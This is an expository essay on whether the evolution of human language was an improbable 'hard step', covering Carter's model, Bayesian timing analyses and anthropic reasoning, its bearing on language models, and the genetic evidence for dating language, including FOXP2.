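# Whether the origin of human language was an improbable evolutionary step, and what that means for language models

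## Hard steps in evolution and the case for counting language among them

Language is the ability to combine words or signs into an unlimited range of messages, and to understand messages that others make this way. Every human society has it, and as far as anyone has established, no other living species does. It also came very late, since life on Earth is about four billion years old and *Homo sapiens* has existed for only a few hundred thousand years. Some researchers conclude that language was evolutionary luck, one of a handful of "hard steps" that life on most Earth-like planets would never get past.

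Computers acquired something close to this ability much faster. Language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from a very large collection of human writing, now write fluently and hold conversations in dozens of languages. If evolution needed luck to arrive at language, one might have expected engineers to struggle with it too. Whether that expectation was sensible depends on whether language really was improbable, what exactly was improbable about it, and whether a system that learns from existing text has to repeat the step that first made language possible.

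### Language, speech and communication

Communication is much more common than language. A bird that calls when it sees a hawk communicates, and so does a firefly that flashes for a mate. Speech, the sounds that people make with the larynx, tongue and lips, is one channel for communication. Speech and language can each exist without the other. Parrots can copy speech without having a language, and Deaf communities have full languages, with their own grammars, that use the hands and face instead of sound.

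Open-ended combination sets language apart. People join meaningful units into larger ones, whose meaning follows from the parts and how they are combined. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but report different events. Either sentence can go inside a longer one ("the nurse believes that the dog bit the man"), which can go inside another, and no rule of grammar limits how often this can be repeated. Linguists call this embedding recursion. In the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory, it results from a single mental operation, Merge, which joins two items into a new unit that can itself be merged.

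A honeybee that has found food, water or a nest site performs a "waggle dance", and other bees work out the location from it and fly there. The dance refers to something out of sight, which few animal signals do. But a bee cannot place one dance inside another, negate a dance or make it conditional, and once the dance is over nothing remains for later bees to improve on. For these reasons, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, do not count the dance as language.

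Prokopenko and colleagues set a demanding standard for language, requiring both recursive combination and a durable memory outside the individual brain, which before writing meant stories, ritual and teaching. Fewer species meet a definition with more requirements, so the apparent rarity of language depends partly on how it is defined. Prokopenko and colleagues accept that biologists keep finding more structure in the signals of birds and whales, some of it combinatorial. But nobody has found open-ended combination in another species, in any channel, and that is the feature the argument about hard steps needs.

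### What makes a step hard

The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea of hard steps at a Royal Society meeting in London. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, described the development of a scientific civilisation as a series of steps, each with some chance of happening per unit of time. The average wait for a step is one divided by that chance. If the average wait is much shorter than the time the planet stays habitable, the step will almost certainly happen and one can ignore it. If the wait is at least a significant fraction of that time, and possibly thousands of times longer, the step is "critical", or "hard" in Carter's later term.

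To count as a hard step, an evolutionary step must be both necessary for observers like us to arise and improbable in the time available.

Eyes, one of Carter's examples, are not improbable enough to be a hard step, because even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere, and eyes evolved many times. Wings are less likely to evolve, since the beginnings of a wing are usually a burden to the animal. Freely turning wheels seem less likely still. Carter knew of no organism that had them (though some bacteria have a rotary motor) and estimated that they would take, on average, at least the age of the Earth to evolve, and probably much longer. Yet neither wings nor wheels are hard steps, because a civilisation can arise among animals that have neither. Language clearly comes closer to meeting this condition, since it is difficult to imagine a scientific civilisation whose members could not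 tell each other what they had found out. The dispute is over whether its origin was improbable.

The average wait for an evolutionary step cannot be estimated from a single planet's history. Carter inferred that there had been at least one hard step from the coincidence that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life. The inference depends on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only in places that produced them. Carter explained such effects with a barn from which wheat keeps disappearing. Catching a mouse in a mousetrap there doesn't show whether mice or rats take most of the wheat, since the trap could not have caught a rat. Likewise, the presence of intelligent life here is no evidence that intelligent life is common, because a planet without it has nobody to notice its absence.

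In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed more direct criteria for a hard step: it must have happened only once in the history of life, and it must involve many genes. They reasoned that a trait involving many genes is unlikely to vanish from a lineage without leaving traces, so if it looks unique, it probably is. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, point out that the case for improbability now rests mainly on uniqueness, and that a trait can end up unique for other reasons, for instance because the first lineage to have it shuts out the competition.

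### How language came onto the list

Carter suggested two hard steps, the origin of the genetic code (the scheme by which DNA specifies proteins) and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Carter did not explain what the breakthrough consisted of, so language is a reasonable interpretation of the phrase but not the only possible one. Mills and colleagues take it to mean some shift in thinking and behaviour after the human line split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos. Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), a magazine account of the debate, describes it as "the appearance of human-level cognitive capabilities, such as language".

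Language was counted as a step in its own right in a 1995 book and paper by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. To explain how some lineages had become so much more complex, they listed eight "major transitions in evolution", which they defined mainly as changes in the way life stores and transmits information. The last is the passage from primate societies to human societies, with language named in brackets. The genetic code fits this definition because it let life store instructions separately from the molecules that carry them out, and language fits because it lets people pass on what they have learned without waiting for genes to change. Prokopenko and colleagues note that when the biologist Ádám Kun compared the major transitions with a separate catalogue of biological codes, the genetic code and human language were the only two codes whose origin was itself a major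 transition.

The environmental scientist Andrew Watson brought together Carter's question and the 1995 list. In *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (2008), he applied Carter's model with a newer estimate that complex life has only about another billion years left on Earth, and arrived at fewer than ten hard steps, with four as the best guess. A University of East Anglia press release, *Is there anybody out there?* (2008), lists the probable four as single-celled bacteria, complex cells, specialised cells that allow complex life forms, and "intelligent life with an established language". Watson put the probability of each at 10 per cent or less, so the chance of all four is at most one in ten thousand over four billion years.

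Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues also considered four transitions in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021): the origin of life, the origin of cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and "the emergence of language and intelligence". They chose these because intelligent life on Earth required them and because scientists remain deeply unsure how often such transitions happen. Their calculation treats language and intelligence as one event and dates it to roughly the present, which is reasonable on a scale of billions of years. But because language, large brains and toolmaking all arrive at the same moment in the calculation, it cannot separate the improbability of language from that of the other two.

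The strongest and most recent claim for language comes from Prokopenko and colleagues, who argue that the two steps that matter most are the genetic code and symbolic language, a pair very like Carter's original one. Both steps, they say, required three things together, which were a mapping from symbols to functions or meanings, an interpreter able to carry out the mapping, and a loop in which the coded information helps to build or maintain the interpreter. They model the passage as a game in which populations move towards a shared code along one direction and get thrown off it along another, like a ball rolling along the ridge of a saddle. They offer this as a conjecture, which gives a reason why language might be hard to start but not an estimate of how hard.

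Mills and colleagues tabulated eight publications on hard steps from 1983 to 2021 and found that every one includes a step for humans, but they could get that result only by merging "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", "human intelligence", "civilization" and similar phrases under the single heading *Homo sapiens*. Researchers who write about hard steps agree that something about humans was improbable, but far fewer have said that it was language.

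Mills and colleagues also argue that it is a category error to use Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's major transitions as a list of hard steps. The 1995 list was not a collection of events leading to humans, and it did not estimate how long each would take. Biologists now usually define a major transition more narrowly, as the emergence of a new kind of evolutionary individual, such as when cells that had lived independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger organism. The colonial life of the Portuguese man o' war meets this definition but has no bearing on human origins. Humans could not exist without oxygen-producing photosynthesis, yet it does not meet the definition. Language does not meet it either, because people who talk to each other still reproduce as individuals.

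This argument seems right, but it removes only one reason for counting language as a hard step. Anyone who still counts it as one has to show that the expected time for it to evolve was long, and its place among the major transitions does not help show this.

### From evolution to engineering

The first arguments from evolution to artificial intelligence (AI) were optimistic. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

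Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, replied that this argument overlooks the selection effect, and they restated it to make its doubtful premises explicit. One doubtful premise is that, because evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. By non-hard they mean that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and that most planets with life end up with intelligence. In the contrasting case, workable designs are so rare that only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces intelligence. People would find that evolution had produced their ancestors in either case, so we cannot tell from human existence alone which case is ours.

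The other doubtful premise is that whatever was non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom think this needs evidence from outside biology that engineers are good at finding new tricks. They add that enough confidence in engineers would make the evolutionary argument unnecessary, because sufficiently clever engineers could solve even problems that would be extremely difficult for blind evolution.

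The argument about language runs the other way, from difficulty to difficulty. It has three links:

1. Language was improbable, so that evolution needed luck to produce it.
2. What was improbable for evolution is hard to engineer.
3. An AI system has to repeat the step in order to have language.

If all three links held, fluent machines should have been a distant prospect. They exist, so at least one link is weak, unless "hard to engineer" means only that it takes several decades of research, or what the machines have is not language in the relevant sense.

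Shulman and Bostrom's premise covers only problems that were easy for evolution, so it doesn't support the inference that what was hard for evolution will be hard for engineers. Carter's example of the wheel counts directly against that inference. By Carter's estimate, evolution would need billions of years to produce a wheel, yet people put wheels in the simplest machines. Part of the reason is that every intermediate form in evolution has to survive on its merits, whereas an engineer can keep a useless half-built wheel until it is finished.

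Still, the link may hold in some cases. If a thing is improbable because very few designs for it work at all, engineers have to search the same thin field that evolution did, though they can search it more cleverly. So it matters what would have made language improbable, and there are at least four candidates:

- Language may have needed a rare combination of mutations: Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a specific set of gene variants, each neutral on its own, which would all have had to spread by chance before the set did anything.
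- There is a start-up problem, in that the first users of a language have nobody to learn it from and nobody who understands them, much as the genetic code is useless without molecular machinery that the code itself specifies.
- Language may have needed unusual cooperation, because signals are worth attending to only where speakers are mostly honest, and individuals can gain by taking information without giving any.
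- Language may have needed a rare ecological opening, some way of life in which even a crude version paid off at once, such as the group scavenging that Szathmáry proposes for *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species.

Only the combination of mutations looks much like a shortage of workable designs. The other three concern the population in which language had to begin and that population's living conditions. Whether an engineer faces them depends on how the machine gets its language.

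A language model acquires language in pretraining, the first stage of its training. Engineers gather trillions of words from web pages, books, articles and computer code, and cut them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over the whole collection. To predict the next token well, the network has to exploit regularities of grammar, meaning and fact, and it learns a good deal of all three, although nobody programs in any grammatical rules. To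 write, it picks a probable token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and converse. People who already had language wrote all the text used in pretraining, except for any that other models generated.

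## What the timing of life on Earth says about a step as recent as language

Scientists can't rerun the history of life to see how often language evolves, but they have dates for a handful of events in that history. Carter's model of hard steps predicts when the hard steps should occur on planets where all of them happened. Language is hard to fit into the model because it came so late and so soon after the changes in the human line that made it possible.

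### Carter's model

In the model, a planet stays habitable for a time *T*, until its star grows too bright. During that time, *n* hard steps have to happen in a fixed order. Each step has a constant chance of happening per unit of time once the previous one is complete, and the average wait for each step is much longer than *T*.

A step with an average wait of 100 billion years has about a 1 per cent chance of happening within one billion years and about a 2 per cent chance within two billion, so the chance grows in proportion to the time. With two such steps, doubling the time doubles the chance of each, so the chance of completing both is four times as high. In general, the chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* grows as *t*<sup>n</sup>. (The full chance is about *t*<sup>n</sup>/*n*! divided by the product of all the average waits, where *n*! is 1 × 2 × ... × *n* and appears because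 the steps must happen in order.) If life needs five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 32 times the chance of completing them.

The same kind of model has described cancer since 1953, as Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Human cancer typically requires six or seven mutations in one cell, each of which would take far longer than a lifetime to appear in any particular cell. But a body has about 30 trillion cells, so one of them often acquires all the mutations. The timing of cancers does follow the power law.

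On the planets where all the steps happened in time, the dates of the steps are distributed like *n* points chosen at random on a timeline of length *T*. The points divide the timeline into *n* + 1 pieces, each with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). So on average the steps are evenly spaced, and the time left after the last one is as long as the gaps between them. The variation in the gaps is about as large as their average length, so the steps in any single history can be quite unevenly spaced.

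The time left over is useful because astronomers and climate scientists can estimate it without knowing any biology. In 1983, Carter noticed that humans had appeared when about half the Sun's life was gone, which suggested one hard step, or perhaps two. The newer estimate that complex life has a billion years left suggests more. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, therefore assumed a window of about six billion years, with five sixths already gone, and raised the estimate to between four and eight steps. Carter preferred five if life began on Earth, and six if it began on Mars and reached Earth inside meteorites.

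Carter's last step is the arrival of very large-brained animals. McCabe and Lucas (2011), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy*, instead make language the last of seven transitions, adapted from Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list. Seven steps fitted the dates badly because the first three came within about half a billion years. Merging those three into one, for a total of five steps, gave the best fit.

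The dates leave the number of hard steps uncertain, however. Hanson and colleagues estimated about 4 from the time Earth has left, and more than 12 from how quickly life first appeared. Five is a reasonable working figure, and the conclusions about language depend very little on the exact number.

### Why the spacing hides the difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom quote an example that the economist Robin Hanson devised in 1998. A person has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, without remembering which combinations have failed. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, and take an average of 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours to open. Only about one person in ten thousand will open all five in time, and we hear only from those who do.

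In Hanson's imagined successful run, the five locks take roughly 18 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 17 minutes and 19 minutes, from shortest to longest. The first two times probably belong to the two easiest locks. The other three don't help tell the remaining locks apart, even though one of those locks is a hundred times harder than another. People who spent ten hours on the four-dial lock ran out of time, so they are not among the successes. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an average time of a million years would take only about 12 to 18 minutes in the runs that succeeded.

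The difficulty of a lock affects how many people open it but hardly affects how long the successful ones took. For life on Earth, we have a record of one success and no count of the failures. In Carter's formulas, the rates of the individual steps cancel out of the expected dates, as long as all the steps are hard.

### At most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees

Suppose language was a hard step and the last of five. Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years, counting from the first oceans. Each of the other four steps was then equally likely to happen at any time in that period, independently of the others. Each had a 6 in 4,400 chance of happening in the last 6 million years, roughly the time since the human line split from that of chimpanzees. The chance that at least one of the four happened then is about 4 × 6/4,400, or 0.5 per cent. With nine steps instead of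 five, it would still be about 1 per cent.

This is why Shulman and Bostrom are confident that at most one hard step has happened since the split. The bound counts against any theory that requires two improbable steps in the human line since then, such as an improbably large brain followed by an improbable language. It also counts against dividing language into two innovations, each a hard step, if both happened in the last few million years.

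But the bound limits only the number of recent hard steps. If there was one, its average wait could have been ten billion years or ten billion billion, just as the successful lock-picker's times would look the same whether the lock took ten hours on average or a million years. The calculation fits equally well with no recent hard steps.

Evolution took four billion years to get to language, but that doesn't show that language was a difficult step. Whatever step completed the making of observers will look recent to the first observers, because they start asking questions soon after it. People would therefore find that language was new even if it had followed easily from some earlier development.

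### Language so soon after large brains

Hanson had already raised a more specific problem in a mailing-list discussion of the Great Filter, his term for whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to develop into a civilisation that spreads through space. Another member had asked whether our ancestors passed through most of the filter during the ice ages, when their brains became verbal. Hanson (1996), in *The Great Filter*, replied that a very hard step such as language was unlikely to have come so soon after the large brains that enabled it, unless some very unusual environment was involved.

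Within Carter's model this is a good objection. Suppose that large brains had to come first and that about a billion years then remained for language to evolve. *great filter hard step math explained intuitively*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why a hard step that does succeed is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the time available. This holds whether its chance of succeeding at all was 4 per cent or one in a million. So if language was a hard step, the chance that it would evolve within the first three million years is about 0.3 per cent. A gap of three million years is about 120 times more probable if language was an easy step, with an average wait of about that length, than if it was a hard one.

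The figure of three million years is a guess, since nobody knows when brains first became good enough for language. If the brains of much earlier apes were already good enough, the gap was longer and the evidence is weaker. Hanson also thought the hard step might have come much earlier, in some basic feature of mammal brains that only needed time to develop. In slides on the same puzzle, Shulman lists a similar possibility, that the ancestor humans share with octopuses and crows had a brain design that happened to be easy to extend. In either case, the human line was partly lucky, but the lucky step came before language.

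A very improbable step can also come quickly, for example if it is possible only for a short time. Large brains use a lot of energy, and a lineage that had them might have died out or lost them within a few million years unless something like language made them useful enough to keep. If the average wait for language were ten billion years and each opportunity lasted three million, only about one opportunity in 3,000 would lead to language, but in those cases language would always appear within three million years.

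An even more extreme case is a step that has only one chance to go right. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a 2025 post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes it as falling into some state and staying there forever, with only a chance that it was the right state. Such a step takes no time, so the dates give no sign of how improbable it was. Hanson and colleagues treat a development that must happen in a limited period or never as nearly equivalent to a step of this kind. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of nervous systems. If the first design to arise takes over all the niches, and most designs cannot be developed into human-level intelligence, then intelligence will be rare, but the planets that have it will show an ordinary timetable. The same might be true of communication in clever primates, if most early systems work well enough to leave no room for anything better.

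Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, modelled the history of life as a chain of states in which catastrophes could send life back to an earlier one. One version had six steps, each with an average wait a thousand times as long as the planet's habitable lifetime. The last three steps were increasingly fragile, and catastrophes threatened the final one at a rate of 5, 20 or 100 per habitable lifetime. Among the histories that completed all six steps in time, the fragile steps bunched together just before the finish when catastrophes were most frequent. At intermediate rates, each step tended to come faster than the one before it.

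A fragile trait cannot last a billion years until the next one evolves. If disasters occasionally wipe out every large-brained lineage, language has to evolve between two disasters, so it appears only in histories where it evolves quickly. In the University of Oxford's *Historical catastrophes may have accelerated major evolutionary changes*, Bonsall describes evolution as "in a race against physics and itself". Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall include larger brains and hierarchical language among the recent changes that earlier versions of the model may have ruled out too quickly as separate hard steps.

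How much this helps depends on how often disasters happen. A hundred per habitable lifetime means about one every 50 million years, and at that rate the chance that language follows large brains within three million years is about 6 per cent, which is much higher than 0.3 per cent but still low. To make three million years a typical gap, something would have to wipe out the large-brained lineages about every three million years. This is not absurd for a few related species of ape, which could die out without an asteroid impact. Shulman and Bostrom considered such setbacks in 2012 and thought that, at plausible rates, they would not change the estimates much, because long quiet periods also give hard steps more time to happen. But their argument applies less well to disasters that threaten only the small branch of life on which language depended.

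So the 1996 objection makes it unlikely that language was a hard step with plenty of time to happen, but it can't exclude a step that had to happen quickly or not at all. The same exceptions weaken the limit of one hard step since the split from chimpanzees, because that limit assumes that steps are permanent and that each could have happened at any time in the rest of the planet's habitable lifetime. These exceptions explain why the dates would look the same if language was improbable, but they aren't evidence that it was.

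### Estimating the waits from the dates

Carter assumed that certain steps were hard and asked how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead started with a list of transitions and used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities based on evidence, to estimate how long each would take on average.

First they needed a prior, which is a distribution of belief before looking at the dates. They let the average wait for each transition lie anywhere between 10<sup>-14</sup> billion years, about the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide, and 10<sup>10</sup> billion years. They gave every factor of ten in this range the same weight, to reflect that even the rough size of the answer was unknown.

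In the main version of the analysis, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, cells with a nucleus 1.8 billion years ago and sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago. The analysis treats language and intelligence as arriving now and assumes Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. For any set of average waiting times for the transitions, the model gives the probability of these dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divided this probability by the probability that all the transitions would happen within Earth's habitable lifetime, to correct for the observation selection effect.

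After that division, the dates still rule out average waits that are much too short, but not very long ones. A transition that took a billion years almost certainly does not have an average wait of 100 million years. But as the assumed waits grow longer, the corrected probability of the dates levels off above zero, so a trillion years and a trillion trillion years fit the record equally well. Without the correction, the same calculation would make it almost certain that every transition happens within 100 billion years.

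The table gives the probability, after the update, that an Earth-like planet's chance of reaching the last transition on the list is higher than the stated value. One in 10<sup>12</sup> corresponds roughly to one star in our galaxy, and one in 10<sup>24</sup> to one star in the observable universe.

| Transitions included | Better than 1 in 100 | Better than 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> | Better than 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> |
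|---|---|---|---|
| Life; language and intelligence | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Life; complex cells; language and intelligence | 0.22% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Life; complex cells; sex | 0.56% | 8.0% | 34% |
| Life; complex cells; sex; language and intelligence | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

For the list of four transitions, the prior alone gave an 18 per cent probability to a chance better than 1 in 100, so the dates cut that probability about 600-fold. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is probably exceptionally rare. Their conclusion does not depend on language, because even in the third row, which leaves out language and intelligence, the chance of getting as far as sexual reproduction is already low.

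The model also favours the idea that language was hard to evolve. It assumes that language and intelligence can evolve as soon as the previous transition on the list is complete, so with four transitions the wait is 1.2 billion years. The result is very different if the clock starts with large brains. The prior gives a 42 per cent probability to average waits of more than a billion years. When the same prior is applied to language alone, with a billion years still to run, that probability falls to about 7 per cent if large brains appeared three million years before language, and to about 19 per cent if they appeared ten million years before. This is Hanson's objection again, and it is strong but not decisive, because the prior includes waits so long that the dates cannot rule them out.

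Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a similar but milder change. They assumed that intelligence could evolve only after vertebrates came onto land, 340 million years ago, and that vertebrates could do so only once the air held enough oxygen. This made faster rates considerably more probable, but more than 60 per cent of the probability remained on rates that would give intelligent life less than one chance in 10<sup>12</sup>.

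The weak point is the prior's upper limit on the average wait. We cannot tell a long wait from an extremely long one using the dates, so the weight given to extremely long waits depends on the prior alone, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that their limit is arbitrary. They therefore worked out how low it would have to be to reverse the result. With three transitions, the limit must be about 40 billion years to give even a 10 per cent probability that the chance of intelligent life is better than one in ten. To raise that probability to 50 per cent, the limit must be about 6 billion years, hardly longer than Earth's habitable lifetime. With four transitions, the two limits are about 16 and 4 billion years.

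They call such limits unrealistically small, given how little anyone knows about these transitions. That seems fair for the origin of life, but whether it is fair for language depends on biology. A rare combination of gene variants could take that long to arise. However, someone who thinks language grew through many small changes, each useful in itself, has good reason to set a much lower limit for this step, and no date in the fossil record would prove them wrong.

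### What our own existence adds

None of these calculations draws a conclusion from the mere fact that observers exist. Philosophers disagree about whether that is correct, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two competing rules with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of these people and have to estimate how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

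Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, since there would be people in your position either way. If you then find you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because after tails only one person in a hundred would be in those rooms.

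Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails therefore starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and the low room number makes the two equally likely again.

Under SSA, if we count ourselves as a sample from observers like us, the existence of language is no evidence that language evolves easily, because all such observers have language. Observers can exist without echolocation, so finding it in bats is evidence about how easily it evolves. If we start out undecided between echolocation evolving on 1 per cent of the planets that have observers and on all of them, finding it in bats makes the second answer 100 times as likely as the first.

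SIA reverses the result of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. It multiplies the weight of each set of rates by the chance that those rates lead to intelligent life, since more planets with intelligent life means more observers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had divided by this same chance, so the two operations cancel and the extremely slow rates lose their support. Language could then hardly have been an astronomically improbable step. It could still have been a fairly hard one, because SIA counts only observers whose situation matches ours. Intelligence took more than four billion years to appear on our planet, and nobody has seen any sign of intelligent life elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that these facts may favour an intermediate difficulty over a very low one.

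SIA is hard to accept for other reasons. It can outweigh nearly any amount of ordinary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the biological evidence makes their one-in-10<sup>1000</sup> case a trillion trillion times as probable as the case in which intelligence evolves easily. Someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against one cent that intelligence evolves easily. SIA also makes it practically certain, before any astronomical observation, that the universe is infinite, and it favours even strange theories if they posit enough copies of us. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set SIA aside because of such consequences, though they accept that it would undermine their result. Shulman and Bostrom leave the choice between the two rules open.

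## When human language appeared

The calculations about hard steps treat language as having appeared roughly now, which is accurate enough on a scale of billions of years. A more precise date is hard to get because speech and signs leave no fossils and the oldest writing is only about 5,000 years old. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence: the DNA of living and ancient people, the bones of the throat and ear, and objects such as beads.

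Researchers also mean different things by the date of language. Some mean when people became able to learn a language if they grew up among others who used one, while others mean when people first used language, which could have been much later. Evidence from throats and ears is relevant only to dating speech.

### The oldest split between living populations

Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago*, estimate a minimum age for the capacity for language from the fact that every human population has language. The 7,000 or so languages in use today have very similar structures. If the capacity had appeared after human populations began to separate, some populations would probably lack it or communicate in a fundamentally different way. None does, so the capacity should be older than the first separation.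 Geneticists broadly agree that the first separation was between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and the ancestors of everyone else.

Geneticists can date the Khoisan split because DNA picks up mutations at a fairly steady rate. The longer two populations have been apart, the more their DNA differs. Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 studies, published between 2007 and 2023, that estimated its date. The median was 110,000 years ago for the three studies of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, 138,000 for the three studies of the Y chromosome, and 136,000 for the nine studies of whole genomes. They settled on 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000.

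The date of the split is the latest by which the capacity for language could have appeared, and the capacity could be much older. Miyagawa and colleagues call any proposal that it arose after the split highly implausible, and they leave open whether it arose suddenly or gradually.

The date of the split is the least secure part of the argument. The ranges of the 15 estimates extend from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago. Miyagawa and colleagues also dismissed an older estimate of 300,000 years as "clearly implausible", but nine months later a study of ancient DNA arrived at almost the same figure. Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, sequenced DNA from 28 people who lived in southern Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago. Living Khoisan people also have ancestors from elsewhere, mostly because of migrations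 in the past few thousand years, and this mixing makes it hard to reconstruct older events from their DNA. The oldest skeletons predate the mixing, and using their DNA puts the split between 310,000 and 240,000 years ago, though the exact figure depends on assumptions about the mutation rate and generation length.

If the older date is right, Miyagawa and colleagues' reasoning implies that the capacity for language is at least 240,000 years old, close to the age of the earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils.

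Populations can also exchange genes after they split, so a useful new capacity could have appeared in one group and then spread to the others. The ancient DNA makes it unlikely that such a capacity spread into the far south. Jakobsson and colleagues found no sign that genes from eastern or western Africa arrived there between about 150,000 to 200,000 years ago and 1,400 years ago. They think genes did occasionally move out of the south, perhaps as early as 70,000 years ago, so it is harder to rule out that a capacity arose there and spread north. The archaeologist Eleanor Scerri, who thinks our species evolved through mating among mobile populations in many parts of Africa, cautioned in Science News' *Ancient southern Africans took genetic evolution in a new direction* that much remains unknown about human evolution across large parts of the continent.

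Culture can also spread without genes. If people already had brains that could handle language, they could have invented it later and passed it from group to group, and it would still be universal today. The argument therefore dates the capacity for language more securely than its use. The linguist Riny Huybregts, who made an earlier version of the argument in 2017, even proposed that the capacity at first served only private thought and that people began to communicate with it later. Bellmann, Witt and Hoeschele (2026), in *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago*, apply the same argument to music, which is also universal. They warn that a universal trait is an imperfect guide to an ancestral biological capacity, because individual development and culture also shape such traits. They suggest testing the argument by looking for a long-separated population that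 lacks some basic component of music and cannot acquire it, which would count against the argument. The same test would work for language.

Miyagawa and colleagues also suggest that language triggered the spread of modern behaviour, such as the regular use of pigments and ornaments, about 100,000 years ago. This claim is weaker than the rest because 135,000 years ago is only the latest possible date for the origin of language, so nobody knows how long people had language before that behaviour became common. If human populations first split 300,000 years ago, language would have taken about 200,000 years to have this effect.

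### FOXP2

A gene that humans needed for language, and that changed at a known time, would date the origin of language more directly. For several years, FOXP2 seemed to be that gene.

In 2001 geneticists traced a speech disorder in a large British family to a change in a single letter of DNA. The fifteen affected relatives, spanning three generations, had trouble with the rapid sequences of mouth movements that fluent speech requires, and also with producing and understanding language. The change disabled one copy of FOXP2, a gene whose protein regulates other genes. In *Human genetics*, Fisher (2019), one of the discoverers, recounts what followed.

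In 2002 two groups reported that the human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee version in two amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, although the gene has changed very little in other primates. The DNA around the gene also seemed to show signs of a selective sweep, in which a useful variant spreads quickly through a population and carries the neighbouring DNA with it. Afterwards nearly everyone has the same stretch of DNA, apart from new mutations that are still rare. A statistic called Tajima's D is negative when there are more rare variants than expected. The value for FOXP2 was low enough to suggest a sweep within the past 200,000 years, which fitted with a recent origin of language.

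In 2007 geneticists recovered the gene from Neanderthal bones and found the same two changes in it. Neanderthals would be unlikely to have these changes if they had arisen in our species within the past 200,000 years. The changes were probably present in the common ancestor of the two species, which lived at least 400,000 years ago. Some researchers tried to defend the idea of a recent sweep by proposing that selection had favored a different variant, in a part of the gene that does not code for protein.

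The original evidence came from three short stretches of the gene in only 20 people. In *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on the whole gene in 53 high-quality genomes from around the world and on a second, larger collection. When they pooled everyone, D was −1.305, which is in the lowest 5 per cent of values for the genome. About three quarters of the pooled group had non-African ancestry, as in the 2002 sample. When they separated the two groups, D was −0.573 for Africans and about −0.66 for everyone else. Neither value was unusual, so the signal had come from mixing people with different population histories.

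The evidence did not support the alternative target either. Atkinson and colleagues found the older version of that variant in 43 per cent of the copies they sampled from the ‡Khomani San of South Africa, who have language like everyone else. They also tested for a much older sweep, but the result was inconclusive.

FOXP2 contributes to speech, but it can't be used to date the origin of language. The two changes in the human version of the gene arose after the split from chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago, and before the split from Neanderthals. Nobody has shown that either change made language possible, and one of them also arose separately in carnivores.

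### Newer genetic evidence

The lesson of FOXP2 also applies to candidate genes found since, such as NOVA1. Its protein controls how nerve cells edit the messages copied from their DNA. Almost all living people have a version that differs by one amino acid from that of Neanderthals, Denisovans (another extinct human group, from Asia) and other mammals. Only six of about 650,000 people in one database lacked this version. In 2025 Robert Darnell's laboratory at Rockefeller University put the modern human version into mice, which changed the calls pups made to their mothers and adult males made to females.

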